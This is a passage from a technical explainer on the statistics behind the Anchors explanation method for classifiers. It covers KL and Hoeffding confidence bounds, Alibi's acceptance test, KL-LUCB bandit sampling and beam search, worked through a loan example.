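In other cases no simple formula gives q, so Seldon's code for Alibi finds it by bisection. It starts with a value that is certainly too low and with p̂ itself, which is certainly high enough, and tests the midpoint. For 96 matches in 100, the condition is KL ≤ 2.303/100 = 0.0230, and the starting values are 0.853 and 0.96. The midpoint, 0.906, has a divergence of 0.0212, which is within the limit, so the bound must be lower. The next midpoint, 0.880, has a divergence of 0.0399, which exceeds the limit, so the bound lies between 0.880 and 0.906. After 16 halvings the gap is less than two millionths.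 The code then returns the outer end of the gap, so that rounding cannot make the range too narrow.

Each bound fails with probability at most δ, so the chance that either fails can be as high as 2δ. *Searching for Actual Causes* (2025) uses the same interval in a similar beam search, but sets n·KL equal to ln(2/δ) to cover both bounds at once. For accepting an anchor, ln(1/δ) is enough, because only an error in the lower bound can cause a bad rule to be accepted.

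### The wider Hoeffding interval

The 2016 version of the method used Hoeffding bounds, which are easier to compute. The lower one is

p̂ − √(β / 2n)

For 96 matches in 100, the lower Hoeffding bound is 0.853, compared with 0.903 from the KL bound. The upper Hoeffding bound is 1.067, which is impossible for a probability.

Hoeffding's inequality allows for the largest variance a yes-or-no outcome can have, 0.25, which occurs at a probability of one half. At a precision of 0.95, the variance is only 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. The KL bound takes this into account, which helps most when precision is high, as it always is for anchors. In *A KL-LUCB Bandit Algorithm for Large-Scale Crowdsourcing*, Mankoff, Nowak and Tánczos (2017) compared the two types of bound on reader ratings from the *New Yorker* cartoon caption contest. Both types found the best caption about equally fast in a contest where its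 average rating was 0.536 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the KL bounds were clearly faster when the best average was 0.8.

The KL range is never wider than the Hoeffding range, because KL(p̂, q) is always at least 2(p̂ − q)² by Pinsker's inequality. The bisection can therefore safely start from the Hoeffding bound.

The number of inputs needed to raise the lower bound to τ = 0.95 with δ = 0.1 differs greatly, as the table shows.

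| Share of inputs that match | Inputs needed, KL bound | Inputs needed, Hoeffding bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 45 | 461 |
| 99% | 94 | 720 |
| 98% | 190 | 1,280 |
| 97% | about 470 | 2,880 |
| 96% | about 2,050 | 11,500 |
| 95.5% | about 8,500 | 46,100 |

With δ = 0.05, the setting in the 2018 paper, all of these numbers rise by 30%, so 45 becomes 59.

### Why rules near the threshold are expensive

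Close to τ, the number of inputs needed is roughly

n ≈ 2β · τ(1 − τ) / (p̂ − τ)²

With the settings above, this is 0.22 divided by the square of the gap, so halving the gap means the test needs about four times as many inputs. If the precision is exactly τ, the test can't be expected to reach a decision within any fixed number of inputs.

In the loan example, the precisions are far from the 0.95 threshold. "High income and no past default" always matches and passes after 45 inputs. "High income and long employment" matches 80% of the time, and at that rate its upper bound falls below 0.95 after 17 inputs. With the guarantor probability raised to 0.95, as in the previous section, "long employment" has a precision of 0.9625 and needs about 1,280 inputs to pass if the observed share equals the true one.

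Most of this effort does very little for the reader. Rules with precisions of 0.96 and 0.94 differ in two inputs out of a hundred, and few people would treat them differently. But a strict test must put them on different sides of the threshold, and it uses most of its queries to do so.

### Two probabilities that are easy to confuse

In the definition of an anchor, τ is the minimum precision a rule must have on perturbed inputs, and δ limits the risk of accepting a rule that falls short of it because of sampling error. If the sampling were repeated many times, a rule with precision below τ should pass the test at most a fraction δ of the time.

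Lowering δ from 0.1 to 0.01 leaves the required precision unchanged but doubles the number of inputs needed, from 45 to 90 when all of them match. Raising τ from 0.95 to 0.99 increases the required precision, and with δ at 0.1, even a perfect rule then needs 230 inputs.

Some later descriptions merge the two. In their 2026 taxonomy, Sarpong and Commey write the condition as a precision of at least 1 − δ, and *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI* (2025) uses 1 − ε instead. Both formulas are usable definitions of a precise rule, but they leave out the uncertainty of the test. They can also mislead someone choosing settings. A reader who puts the software's δ = 0.1 into the taxonomy's formula will conclude that the anchors have a precision of at least 0.90, and that lowering δ to 0.01 would raise this to 0.99. In the software, lowering δ would only lead to more sampling.

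Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish the two, but their condition, P(prec(A) ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ, is awkward if taken literally, because the precision of A is a fixed number and the probability is therefore 1 or 0. The condition makes sense as a property of the procedure. If the precision of A is below τ, the chance, before any sampling, that the test will accept A is at most δ.

One could instead treat the unknown precision as random and calculate the probability that it exceeds τ given the data. This requires a prior, which specifies how likely each precision was before seeing the data. If every value from 0 to 1 was equally likely, the probability that the precision is at least 0.95 is 91% after 45 matches in 45 samples, and 57% after 96 in 100. A different prior would change these figures, and the KL bound does not provide one.

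The difference matters to anyone who looks at many anchors, because δ does not limit the share of bad rules among those that pass. Suppose that in 100 explanations, the rule has a precision of 0.94 in 90 cases and 0.99 in the other 10. Each rule is tested on 45 inputs and passes if all of them match. A 0.94 rule passes with probability 6.2% and a 0.99 rule with probability 63.6%, so on average 5.6 of the weaker rules and 6.4 of the better ones pass. Nearly half of the accepted rules are therefore below the threshold, even though each test has at most a 10% chance of accepting such a rule.

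### The test in the paper and the test in Alibi

The test in the 2018 paper keeps drawing inputs until both bounds lie on the same side of τ.

Seldon's code is more lenient. A non-empty rule passes if its observed precision is at least τ and the lower bound exceeds τ − 0.05. At τ = 0.95, the lower bound only has to exceed 0.90. If 96% of the inputs match, about 91 inputs are enough, compared with about 2,050 under the paper's test. With a beam width of 1 and δ = 0.1, a rule with an observed precision of at least 0.95 needs at most 138 inputs. Seldon's *anchor tabular* reference page lists 0.1 as the default δ for tables.

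The saving is considerable, and an explanation tool probably needs it. But the level that the test certifies is 0.90, whereas Seldon's documentation describes the guarantee as a precision of at least the chosen threshold with confidence 1 − δ. The code does not check that condition, and the gap is easy to demonstrate with the loan example. Set the guarantor probability to 0.92. The precision of "long employment" is then

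0.92 + 0.25 − 0.92 × 0.25 = 0.94

The rule "long employment" is not an anchor at τ = 0.95. Suppose it reaches the test with 100 inputs. The code accepts it if at most four inputs fail to match, draws another 100 if exactly five fail, and discards it if six or more fail. Including the runs with extra draws, the code accepts the rule about 35% of the time. On the same 100 inputs, the paper's test would accept it only with zero or one mismatch, which happens 1.5% of the time. Wrongly accepting the rule would also change the explanation, because "long employment" has higher coverage than "high income and no past default" and would replace it.

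A precision of 0.94 instead of 0.95 is harmless for most purposes, but the difference matters when someone reports "precision above 0.95 with 90% confidence" based on the default settings. A user can use the threshold to require a lower bound above 0.95 only by setting it to 1, and then a single mismatch disqualifies a rule.

The code also applies a margin when the observed precision is below τ, and continues sampling only while the upper bound is at least τ + 0.05. At τ = 0.95 this limit is 1, and the upper bound is below 1 as soon as one input fails to match. So the code immediately discards every rule whose observed precision is under 0.95. A rule with a true precision of 0.97 has six or more mismatches in 100 inputs about 8% of the time. The code then discards it, whereas the paper's test would continue sampling.

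For the empty rule, the lower bound must exceed τ itself. With the default settings for tables, the code decides this on the first 100 inputs, so the empty rule passes only if at most one of them fails to match. If a classifier gives 97% of all perturbed inputs the same label, the empty rule is the best possible anchor, but it passes in only 19% of runs. In the other runs, the search continues to longer rules, where the test is more lenient, and a rule with one irrelevant predicate can pass with the same precision of 0.97. On imbalanced data, a short anchor with a precision close to the overall share of the label it predicts is therefore weak evidence that its predicates matter.

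### Checking the bounds again and again

The Chernoff bound holds when the number of inputs is chosen in advance. But both versions of the test check the bounds, draw more inputs if the result is unclear, and check again with the same β, so each check gives a bad rule another chance to pass by luck.

How much this matters depends on how often the test is run. With δ = 0.1, a single test after 45 inputs accepts a rule with a precision just under 0.95 with probability 9.9%, which is within the limit. If the test is run after every input, the rule can also pass at the 96th input with one mismatch among the first 45, provided all the others match. This adds 1.7 percentage points, bringing the total to 11.6%, which exceeds δ, and later tests raise it further.

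If we apply the test only after every 100 inputs, it accepts the rule at the first check with probability 3.7%, and at one of the first three checks with probability 5.9%. The risk grows with more checks, but it stays below 10% for a while because the Chernoff bound usually overstates the risk at a single check.

It doesn't stay there under the paper's test, which continues until one of the bounds has passed τ. Chance fluctuations eventually push the result past any fixed β, even if the precision is exactly τ. For a rule just below the threshold, the final decision is close to a coin flip, whatever the value of δ. Ribeiro and colleagues describe no correction for this, so the stated guarantee fails for such rules. This affects only rules very near τ, where an error matters least to the reader. For a rule well below the threshold, more sampling soon makes acceptance very unlikely.

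The problem is smaller in Alibi. At τ = 0.95 with a beam width of 1, the code reaches a decision after at most three looks, because it immediately discards rules whose estimated precision is below 0.95 and accepts the others by the time they have 138 inputs. A rule with a precision of exactly 0.90 that has 100 inputs at the first look passes in about 2.6% of runs. So the certificate at 0.90 is reliable in this case for a single rule chosen in advance, even though the code makes no allowance for repeated looks.

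The standard remedy is a confidence sequence, which *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) defines as a series of intervals that is valid over an unlimited period. In a 90% confidence sequence, all the intervals contain the true value with probability 0.9, whereas an ordinary 90% interval has that probability only at each sample size taken separately. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) notes that the "for all t" is inside the probability statement, so an analyst can stop whenever the data look convincing.

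For KL bounds, one way to get this is to let β grow slowly with the number of inputs, n. Mankoff and colleagues proved such a bound, in which β grows with log log n, and they note that growth at this rate is unavoidable. When KL-LUCB compares candidate rules, it also uses a larger β that grows as sampling continues, so the uncorrected β affects only the acceptance test.

Another correction is easy to add for yes-or-no outcomes. For each precision q between 0.95 and 1, it divides the probability of the observed matches under q by their probability under 0.95, then averages these ratios over all q in that range. If the rule's true precision is 0.95 or less, the probability that the average ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ, however often one checks. This is a form of the sequential probability ratio test, which Howard and colleagues generalise. At δ = 0.1 the average has to reach 10, which takes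 71 matches in a row instead of 45, or about 3,700 inputs instead of 2,050 if 96% match. Closing this gap in the paper's test would therefore take less than twice as many samples.

### Testing many rules

When a search tests m rules and each test has failure probability δ, the chance of at least one false acceptance can be as high as m·δ. The usual correction is to divide δ by m.

Seldon's code does something close to this when the beam is wide. It divides δ by

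1 + (B − 1) · (number of features)

where the features are the available predicates. A search with d predicates lasts at most d rounds and tests at most B rules in each, so there can be B·d tests. The code's divisor falls short of that by d − 1. With B = 10 and 12 predicates it is 109 for up to 120 tests, which is nearly enough. β rises from 2.30 to 6.99, and a rule with 96% matches needs about 276 inputs instead of 91. With B = 1, though, the divisor is 1, and the code makes no correction for up to 12 tests. The paper passes the full δ to each test and does not mention dividing it.

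Even dividing δ by B·d would not complete the proof, because the bandit algorithm picks rules for their high observed precision, and the test then reuses the inputs on which that precision was observed. Suppose 20 candidates each have a precision of 0.94 and have been tried on 45 separate inputs. There is a 72% chance that at least one of them has matched every time. If the search picks that one and tests it on the same inputs, it passes the paper's test at δ = 0.1. Dividing δ by the number of rules tested would leave it unchanged, since only one is tested. Dividing δ by 20, the number of candidates, would solve the problem, as would testing on fresh inputs.

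The example exaggerates what happens in a real search. The bandit comparison often draws several hundred inputs for close contenders, and after that many, a 0.94 rule rarely looks much better than it is. The example shows that this gap in the proof can matter, but not how often real searches return a substandard rule. The difference between the documented guarantee and Alibi's test at 0.90, however, is in the code, and anyone can reproduce it with a rule of known precision.

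Published checks of finished anchors don't separate these causes. *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (2019) used formal reasoning to look for inputs that satisfy an anchor but that a boosted-tree model labels differently from the instance being explained. Such inputs existed for 80.5% of the anchors on census income data, 99.4% on data about reoffending, and only 3.0% on loan data. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) defends this no-exceptions standard because the 2018 paper describes an anchor as a rule under which changes to the other features "do not matter". But an anchor with a precision of 0.95 may have exceptions by definition, so finding one doesn't show that the statistical test went wrong. The shortfalls that *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees* found are more relevant because they concern precision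 itself, but they could come from the test, the perturbation distribution or the search.

In the 2018 paper, Ribeiro and colleagues measured the average precision of anchors on held-out rows for three datasets and three types of model. Seven of the nine averages were between 95.6% and 99.7%. The other two, both on the reoffending data, were 94.8% for boosted trees and 93.4% for a neural network, so some anchors must have been below 95% on those rows. The acceptance test may still have worked correctly in these two cases, because it used perturbed inputs built from a different part of the data, whereas the held-out rows described real people.

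## Choosing among candidate rules with KL-LUCB

Before running the acceptance test, the search has to pick the B most precise of many candidates. The first round of the loan example has four candidates, with precisions of 0.70, 0.65, 0.65 and 0.25. The search has to estimate these precisions from queries, each of which shows only whether one input for one candidate matched.

Ribeiro and colleagues treat the choice among candidate rules as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler choosing among slot machines, or arms, with unknown payout rates. In Anchors, each candidate rule is an arm. Pulling it means querying the classifier on one perturbed input. The reward is 1 if the label matches the classifier's label for the original input and 0 otherwise, so an arm's average reward is the rule's precision.

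### Finding the best arm is different from earning the most

The gambler wants to win as much as possible while playing, whereas in Anchors a matching label is useful only as information about which arm is best when the sampling ends. Statisticians call this problem best-arm identification. *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models* (Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier, 2014) traces it back to work on ranking problems in the 1950s.

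*Minimisation du regret vs. Exploration pure* (Kaufmann, 2014) illustrates the difference with a medical trial. A doctor who wants to cure as many trial patients as possible should soon give nearly all of them the treatment that looks best, but one who wants to learn which treatment to prescribe after the trial must also keep testing the treatments that look almost as good.

The two goals lead to very different sampling. Kaufmann (2015), in *The information complexity of sequential resource allocation*, compares KL-UCB, which maximises reward, with KL-LUCB on six arms. In the example runs, KL-UCB used 1,289 of its 1,499 draws on the best arm and 111 on the second-best. KL-LUCB used 771 of its 1,546 draws on the best arm and 459 on the second-best. A reward-maximising algorithm would be a poor choice for Anchors because it would sample the runner-up too rarely to show whether the leader is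 really better.

Sampling all candidates equally is also wasteful. A few dozen inputs are enough to show that a rule with a precision of 0.25 is worse than one with 0.70, and further queries on the weaker rule don't help to separate 0.70 from 0.65. More samples should go to the candidates near the cutoff. In Kaufmann's 2014 example of finding the best three of six arms, KL-LUCB made 676 of its 1,044 draws from the third and fourth arms, which are on either side of the cutoff.

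### The algorithm and its guarantees

KL-LUCB uses the KL confidence bounds of the previous section, with a larger β. To find the single best candidate it works as follows.

1. Draw some inputs for every candidate and compute each observed precision.
2. Take the candidate with the highest observed precision as the leader.
3. Compute the lower bound of the leader and the upper bounds of all the others. The candidate with the highest upper bound is the challenger.
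4. If the challenger's upper bound exceeds the leader's lower bound by at most ε, stop and return the leader.
5. Otherwise draw more inputs for the leader and the challenger, update their observed precisions, and go back to step 2.

To find the best B candidates, the algorithm puts the B candidates with the highest observed precision in a top group. It then samples the candidate in the group with the lowest lower bound and the candidate outside it with the highest upper bound. It repeats these steps until that upper bound exceeds that lower bound by at most ε, then returns the group.

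For a single best candidate, Ribeiro and colleagues state the guarantee as

P( prec(A) ≥ prec(A\*) − ε ) ≥ 1 − δ

where A is the rule returned and A\* is the most precise candidate. For a returned set S of B rules, with S\* as the true best B, it becomes

P( min prec(A) over S ≥ min prec(A′) over S\* − ε ) ≥ 1 − δ

If all the relevant bounds are correct when the algorithm stops, no rule it left out is more precise than any rule it kept by more than ε. This follows because an omitted rule's precision is at most its upper bound, that upper bound is at most ε above any kept rule's lower bound, and the kept rule's precision is at least its lower bound.

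This is stronger than the formula for sets. Suppose three candidates have precisions of 0.99, 0.90 and 0.85, with B = 2 and ε = 0.1. The formula requires only that the worse of the two kept rules has a precision of at least 0.80, so the algorithm could keep the rules with precisions 0.90 and 0.85 and lose the best one. The stopping rule prevents this when the bounds are correct, because 0.99 exceeds 0.85 by more than ε.

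Neither version includes the precision threshold τ. With ε = 0.1, KL-LUCB may return a rule with a precision of 0.87 although another candidate has 0.96 and would qualify as an anchor. This should be rare, since after a hundred or more inputs the better rule will nearly always have the higher observed precision. But the guarantee doesn't exclude it, and a search that keeps only one rule would then build a longer anchor than necessary.

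### Why β grows with the candidates and the rounds

For the acceptance test, β is ln(1/δ), or 2.30 at δ = 0.1. For KL-LUCB, Seldon's code computes

β = L + ln L, with L = ln(405.5 · K · t^1.1 / δ)

where K is the number of candidates and t the round. With K = 4 and δ = 0.1, β is 11.97 in round 1 and 14.73 in round 10. With 400 candidates it would already be 16.96 in round 1. Bandit researchers call this quantity the exploration rate.

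The guarantee needs every relevant bound to hold in every round, so the risks from repeated checks and from many candidates both count. Adding them up shows how fast β has to grow. Leave out the ln L term for a moment and write k for the constant 405.5. When a candidate has received u batches of inputs, at least u rounds have passed, so its bound fails at that point with probability at most

e^(−β) = δ / (k · K · u^1.1)

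The sum of 1/u^1.1 over all u is less than 11. The total risk over all K candidates and all rounds is therefore at most 11δ/k, which is below δ if k exceeds 11. The exponent must exceed 1 because the sum of 1/u grows without limit. Kaufmann's slides give the general form of this condition, in which the constant must exceed 1 + 1/(α − 1) for an exponent α above 1.

Seldon's constant is much larger than 11, and the ln L term makes β larger still. According to the comments in the code, the constants come from the experiments in the 2013 paper by Kaufmann and Kalyanakrishnan. A different style of proof helps to explain them. It considers each round t separately, and then has to allow for the fact that the number of inputs a candidate has received by round t is itself random. Kaufmann (2016), in *Modèles de bandit*, gives an inequality for this case, in which the failure probability is at most

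2e · (ln t + 1) · β · e^(−β)

The extra ln L roughly cancels the factor β in front of e^(−β). The factor ln t + 1 makes the sum over rounds much larger, so k must be larger too. *Adaptive Sampling for Coarse Ranking* (2018) uses a rate of the same form for a related ranking problem. Its condition on the constant comes to about 1,142 for two groups and an exponent of 1.1.

By the simpler argument, the total probability that Alibi's bounds fail is less than 0.3% of δ, so the comparison is far more cautious than δ requires. This caution requires more queries, because the number of inputs needed is proportional to β.

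In Alibi, t counts batches of 100 inputs per sampled candidate instead of single draws. This lowers β, and it is valid because the algorithm checks its bounds only once per batch. However, t resets to 1 each time the search moves on to longer rules, while candidates keep the inputs from earlier rounds that match them. The proof assumes fresh data, so it doesn't strictly cover these later comparisons. The large constant probably makes up for this in most cases.

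### The first round of the loan example

Let K = 4, δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, and draw inputs in batches of 100. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the observed precisions always equal the true ones. After one batch per candidate, with β = 11.97, the algorithm has these figures:

| Candidate | Observed precision | Bound used |
|---|---|---|
| E (long employment) | 0.70 | lower, 0.458 |
| I (high income) | 0.65 | upper, 0.848 |
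| N (no past default) | 0.65 | upper, 0.848 |
| no guarantor | 0.25 | upper, 0.489 |

The leader is E, and I and N tie as challengers. The gap is 0.848 − 0.458 = 0.390, well above 0.1, so the algorithm continues.

"No guarantor" receives no more queries. Its upper bound rises from 0.489 to 0.522 by the end because β grows slowly with t, but the upper bounds of I and N never fall below 0.73. KL-LUCB doesn't eliminate the candidate and could sample it again if its upper bound became the highest. In Alibi the candidate needs no batch, because about 40 of the 100 inputs already drawn for the empty rule have no guarantor, which is enough to keep its upper bound below the others.

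The remaining effort goes into separating 0.70 from 0.65. The algorithm samples E in every round and alternates between I and N, so when I and N have n inputs each, E has about 2n. The approximation from the previous section puts either KL bound, after m inputs, at a distance from the observed precision p of roughly

√( 2p(1 − p) · β / m )

The upper bound for I or N is then about 0.65 + √(0.455β/n), and the lower bound for E is about 0.70 − √(0.21β/n). The algorithm stops when the first exceeds the second by at most 0.1, which means

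√(0.455β/n) + √(0.21β/n) ≤ 0.15

The left side is 1.133 · √(β/n), so n must be at least 57β. By that time β is about 15.4, which gives n ≈ 880 and a total of 4n ≈ 3,500 queries.

Calculating the exact KL bounds batch by batch confirms the estimate. The algorithm stops after 16 further rounds, when the upper bound for I and N is 0.734 and the lower bound for E is 0.636. By then it has used 3,600 queries, of which 3,500 went to the three close candidates (1,700 to E and 900 each to I and N) and 100 to "no guarantor". In a real run the observed precisions fluctuate, so the total will be somewhat higher or lower.

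Equal sampling with the same bounds would take 1,200 inputs per candidate, or 4,800 in all. The saving is modest here because only one of the four candidates is clearly bad. With 16 more candidates at 0.25, KL-LUCB would need about 5,600 queries and equal sampling at least 26,000.

With the smaller exploration rate from Kaufmann's slides, which has a constant just above 11 and no extra logarithm, the search in the original example would finish after 2,000 queries. The guarantee would be the same by her theorem, so a user willing to edit Alibi's code could save nearly half of the queries in this comparison.

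All three close candidates lie within 0.1 of the best, so the guarantee allows the algorithm to return any of them. After 3,500 queries, though, E will have the highest observed precision in roughly 99 out of 100 runs. Picking E is then correct, but E is not part of the best anchor, so a search that keeps a single rule would do better with I or N.

### How the cut and the tolerance affect the cost

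The number of queries depends heavily on B, the number of rules the search keeps, because B determines which candidates the algorithm has to separate. The same calculation for other values of B gives the following totals.

| Rules kept (B) | Precisions on either side of the cut | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 and 0.65 | 3,600 |
| 2 | 0.65 and 0.65 | about 6,800 |
| 3 | 0.65 and 0.25 | 400 |

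Keeping three rules takes a ninth as many samples as keeping one, since the initial batches already separate the three from the fourth candidate. Keeping two takes the most samples, because the algorithm has to choose between I and N, which are equally good. If B is at least as large as the number of candidates, Alibi returns them all without comparing them.

The tie between I and N ends only because of ε. Once both bounds are close enough to 0.65, the gap between them falls below 0.1 and the algorithm keeps whichever candidate is ahead. With ε = 0, sampling would continue until one of the bounds was wrong, which might never happen, because correct bounds can't separate two identical precisions. Kaufmann and colleagues also say that the tolerance is necessary if the arms on either side of the cut have equal means.

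Even without an exact tie, a smaller tolerance requires many more queries. For B = 1, the approximation gives about 8,500 queries at ε = 0.05 and about 37,000 at ε = 0. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that KL-LUCB can need a very large number of samples, and they suggest raising ε or δ, or limiting the number of samples. Raising δ from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers β by only about 0.8 out of 15, and the number of queries by about 5%, because δ appears only inside a logarithm. Alibi's KL-LUCB loop has no limit on the number of samples, so ε is the practical setting to change.

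Ties between very precise rules take far fewer inputs to settle. When two candidates both match every time, the upper bound is 1 and the lower bound is e^(−β/n), so 200 inputs for each are enough to bring the gap below 0.1. This helps in the later rounds of a search, when several long rules may have precisions near 1. The comparisons that need the most inputs are usually between short rules with middling precisions.

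KL-LUCB can need many queries on long texts. If no single word has much effect on the label, all one-word rules have about the same precision, so the choice among them hardly matters. With 100 such candidates at a precision of 0.5, the approximation still gives nearly 300,000 queries for B = 1.

### What theory says about the number of queries

The bound that Kaufmann and Kalyanakrishnan proved in 2013 depends on the Chernoff information between arms. For two precisions x and y, let z be the value between them for which

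KL(z, x) = KL(z, y)

This common value is the Chernoff information, written d\*(x, y). It measures how surprising an observed precision of z would be, which is the same under x and under y. The smaller it is, the more samples are needed to tell x and y apart. It is 0.114 for 0.70 and 0.25, and 0.0014 for 0.70 and 0.65, about 80 times smaller.

To get the difficulty of the whole problem, one chooses a dividing value c between the precisions on either side of the cut and adds up 1/d\*(p, c) over the precisions p of all candidates. The smallest such sum over all choices of c is called H\*. As Kaufmann's slides state it, the average number of draws without a tolerance is at most

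4α · H\* · (M + ln M) + a constant, with M = ln( k · K · (H\*)^α / δ )

For the four loan candidates and B = 1, H\* is about 8,100. "No guarantor" contributes 10 of this and the three close candidates contribute the rest, which matches where the queries go.

The bound is almost useless as a forecast of the total number of draws. The proof requires an exponent α above 2, whereas Alibi uses 1.1. Even at the smallest permitted values and without the additive constant, the bound is more than 1.6 million draws, compared with the 37,000 or so estimated above for ε = 0. Kaufmann and colleagues proved that any algorithm with the same guarantee needs a minimum number of draws on average, which is about 750 for the loan example. The gap between 750 and 37,000 suggests that better algorithms are possible, although these bounds don't show how close to 750 they could get at δ = 0.1.

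### Racing as an alternative

The main alternative to this kind of adaptive sampling is racing, which samples all remaining candidates equally and removes a candidate once its bounds show that it is worse than the leader. When searching for several best arms, a racing algorithm can also accept a clear winner early. Kaufmann and Kalyanakrishnan compared the two approaches and found "strong evidence" in favour of adaptive sampling. Their experiments, shown in Kaufmann's 2014 slides, used problems with up to 60 arms.

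In the loan example, racing and KL-LUCB need almost the same number of samples. With the same bounds and tolerance, racing would remove "no guarantor" after the first batch and then draw 1,200 inputs for each of the other three, for a total of 3,700 against 3,600 for KL-LUCB. The difference is larger when the remaining candidates differ in difficulty, because racing samples the easier ones as often as the hard ones until it can remove them. Kaufmann and colleagues found that with only two candidates and yes-or-no outcomes, equal sampling is close to the best possible strategy.

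Later work has made racing more attractive. Kaufmann (2016), in *The information complexity of best-arm identification*, presents a racing algorithm that tests two candidates jointly instead of waiting for their separate intervals to come apart. If both have n inputs and m is the average of their observed precisions, it removes the worse one when

n · KL(p̂₁, m) + n · KL(p̂₂, m) > β

For 0.70 and 0.65, the sum of the two divergences is 0.00285, so n has to exceed β/0.00285. Separate intervals stop overlapping only at about β/0.00143, which is twice as many inputs. They require more inputs than necessary because they allow for both estimates being far off in unfavourable directions at once, which is much less likely than either error alone. The result in the slides has no tolerance ε, so someone would have to add one before using this test in Anchors.

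Racing is also easier to run in parallel, because all the remaining candidates need inputs at the same time. A classifier that handles thousands of inputs per call may finish a racing round about as quickly as a KL-LUCB round that uses only two candidates. The 2013 paper compares the methods by number of draws, so it doesn't show which is faster in practice.

### Newer bandit algorithms

Every KL-LUCB bound widens with the number of candidates, K. With four candidates, ln K contributes 1.4 to β, but with 200 it contributes 5.3, about a third of the total in round 1. The lil-KLUCB algorithm of Mankoff and colleagues removes this term from the challengers' bounds and keeps it only in the leader's, where it is unavoidable. It also uses the slowly growing β from the previous section. The caption contest receives about 5,000 entries per week, so the algorithm should suit long texts, which produce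 many candidate rules, better than small tables. Its stated guarantee is 1 − 2δ instead of 1 − δ, so a fair comparison would run it with half the δ. Mankoff and colleagues analyse only the search for a single best arm, but say that their arguments also apply to finding the best B.

lil-KLUCB is essentially a special case of LUCB++, from *The Simulator* (2017). LUCB++ selects the best B arms in the same way as the original LUCB algorithm and changes only the confidence bounds. This would make it fairly easy to add to existing Anchors code, since the sampling loop could stay as it is.

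The Track-and-Stop algorithm from *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence* (2016) changes how the arms are sampled. It uses the current estimates to calculate each arm's ideal share of the draws, then samples to match those shares. The paper proves that this is asymptotically optimal, meaning that the average number of draws approaches the theoretical minimum as δ goes to zero. Anchors uses a δ of 0.05 or 0.1, which is far from that limit, and the result doesn't show how large the gain would be at those values.

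If there are too many candidates to sample each one even once, the algorithm can start with a random selection. Aziz, Anderton and colleagues (2018), in *Pure Exploration in Infinitely-Armed Bandit Models with Fixed-Confidence*, run KL-LUCB on such a selection to find an arm that is within ε of the top fraction of all arms. They cite an earlier method in which the number of arms drawn is ln(2/δ) divided by that fraction. For the top 5% at δ = 0.1, this is 60 candidates, regardless of how long the full list is. For Anchors, a random selection could easily miss the few words that determine a prediction, because they may make up much less than 5% of a long text.

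All of these algorithms stop once they reach a required level of confidence, so the number of queries is unknown in advance. Someone who pays for each query may prefer to fix a budget and get the most reliable choice it allows. Kaufmann and Kalyanakrishnan proposed a fixed-budget version, KL-LUCB-E, but Kaufmann and colleagues point out that using it requires knowing beforehand how hard the problem is. For Anchors, the difficulty depends on the candidates' precisions, which the queries are meant to estimate.

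## Building the rule by beam search

KL-LUCB picks the most precise rules from a list of candidates. The surrounding search generates this list, starting from the empty rule and adding one predicate to its rules each round.

Checking every rule is practical only when there are few predicates, because p predicates give 2^p rules. The loan example has 16 rules, and a table with twelve predicates has 4,096. A text of 133 words, the average length of the Yelp reviews mentioned earlier, has about 10^40. Even if we consider only rules of exactly three words, there are 383,306 of them, and testing each on 45 inputs, the fewest that can get a rule accepted at δ = 0.1, would take 17 million queries.

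Ribeiro and colleagues also considered labelling one very large set of perturbed inputs and giving it to an existing rule learner. They rejected the idea because inputs such as text would need too many samples and queries.

### The greedy version

Greedy search keeps one rule at a time. In each round it tries adding each unused predicate to that rule and keeps the most precise result. It stops as soon as the current rule passes the acceptance test. With p predicates, it evaluates at most p(p + 1)/2 rules, or 8,911 for the 133-word text.

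In the loan example, greedy search first compares the precision of four conditions: long employment (E, 0.70), high income (I, 0.65), no past default (N, 0.65) and no guarantor (0.25). It picks E, which has the highest precision. In the second round, "E and I" and "E and N" tie at 0.80, and either choice leads to "E, I and N" in the third. That rule has a precision of 1, but its coverage is 0.125, half the coverage of "I and N".

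Ribeiro and colleagues note that the greedy version can't undo a bad choice and doesn't take coverage into account, relying instead on short rules usually being broad. Both weaknesses matter here. E looks best on its own because it often combines with a guarantor, which this applicant doesn't have, and the greedy search can't remove E after adding it to the rule.

A final pass that tries deleting each predicate would fix this particular rule, because "E, I and N" still has a precision of 1 without E. Neither the published algorithm nor Alibi's code includes such a pass.

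### The beam search of Algorithm 2

The beam search, Algorithm 2 in the 2018 paper, keeps up to B rules in each round and separately stores the best anchor found so far. At the start there is no best anchor, and the pseudocode gives the set of kept rules as ∅. This must mean a set containing only the empty rule, because a set with no rules would leave nothing to extend and the search would end at once.

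Each round extends every kept rule by one predicate and discards the extensions that cover no more than the best anchor so far. KL-LUCB picks the B most precise of the remaining candidates. Any of these that passes the precision threshold τ becomes the new best anchor if it covers more than the current one. All B rules go into the next round, whether or not they passed, and the search ends when no candidates remain.

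Adding a predicate can never raise a rule's coverage, so if a candidate covers no more than the best anchor so far, neither will any rule built from it. The search can therefore discard that candidate without missing a better anchor. Discarding candidates for low precision would be unsafe because precision can rise or fall as a rule grows. For example, "I" has a precision of only 0.65, but adding one predicate can raise it to 1.

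In practice, Alibi estimates coverage by drawing 10,000 perturbed inputs once and counting how many satisfy each rule. It uses the same inputs for every rule, so an extension's estimated coverage, like its true coverage, can't exceed its parent's. The estimates can still rank two rules with nearly equal coverage in the wrong order.

The discarding step is also why greedy search is the special case B = 1. Once the single kept rule is an anchor, none of its extensions can have higher coverage, so the search discards them all and the next round has no candidates.

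With B = 2, the first round of the loan example keeps E and one of the tied rules, say I. The second round then has five different candidates, including "I and N".

| Round | Greedy search keeps | Beam search with B = 2 keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | E (0.70) | E (0.70) and I (0.65) |
| 2 | "E and I" (0.80) | "I and N" (1.00) and "E and I" (0.80) |
| 3 | "E, I and N" (1.00) | nothing, as no candidate covers more than 0.25 |
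| Coverage of the result | 0.125 | 0.25 |

If the first round keeps N instead of I, the result is the same. Both searches evaluate nine rules, but the wider beam needs more queries to settle the tie between I and N.

### What the guarantee leaves open

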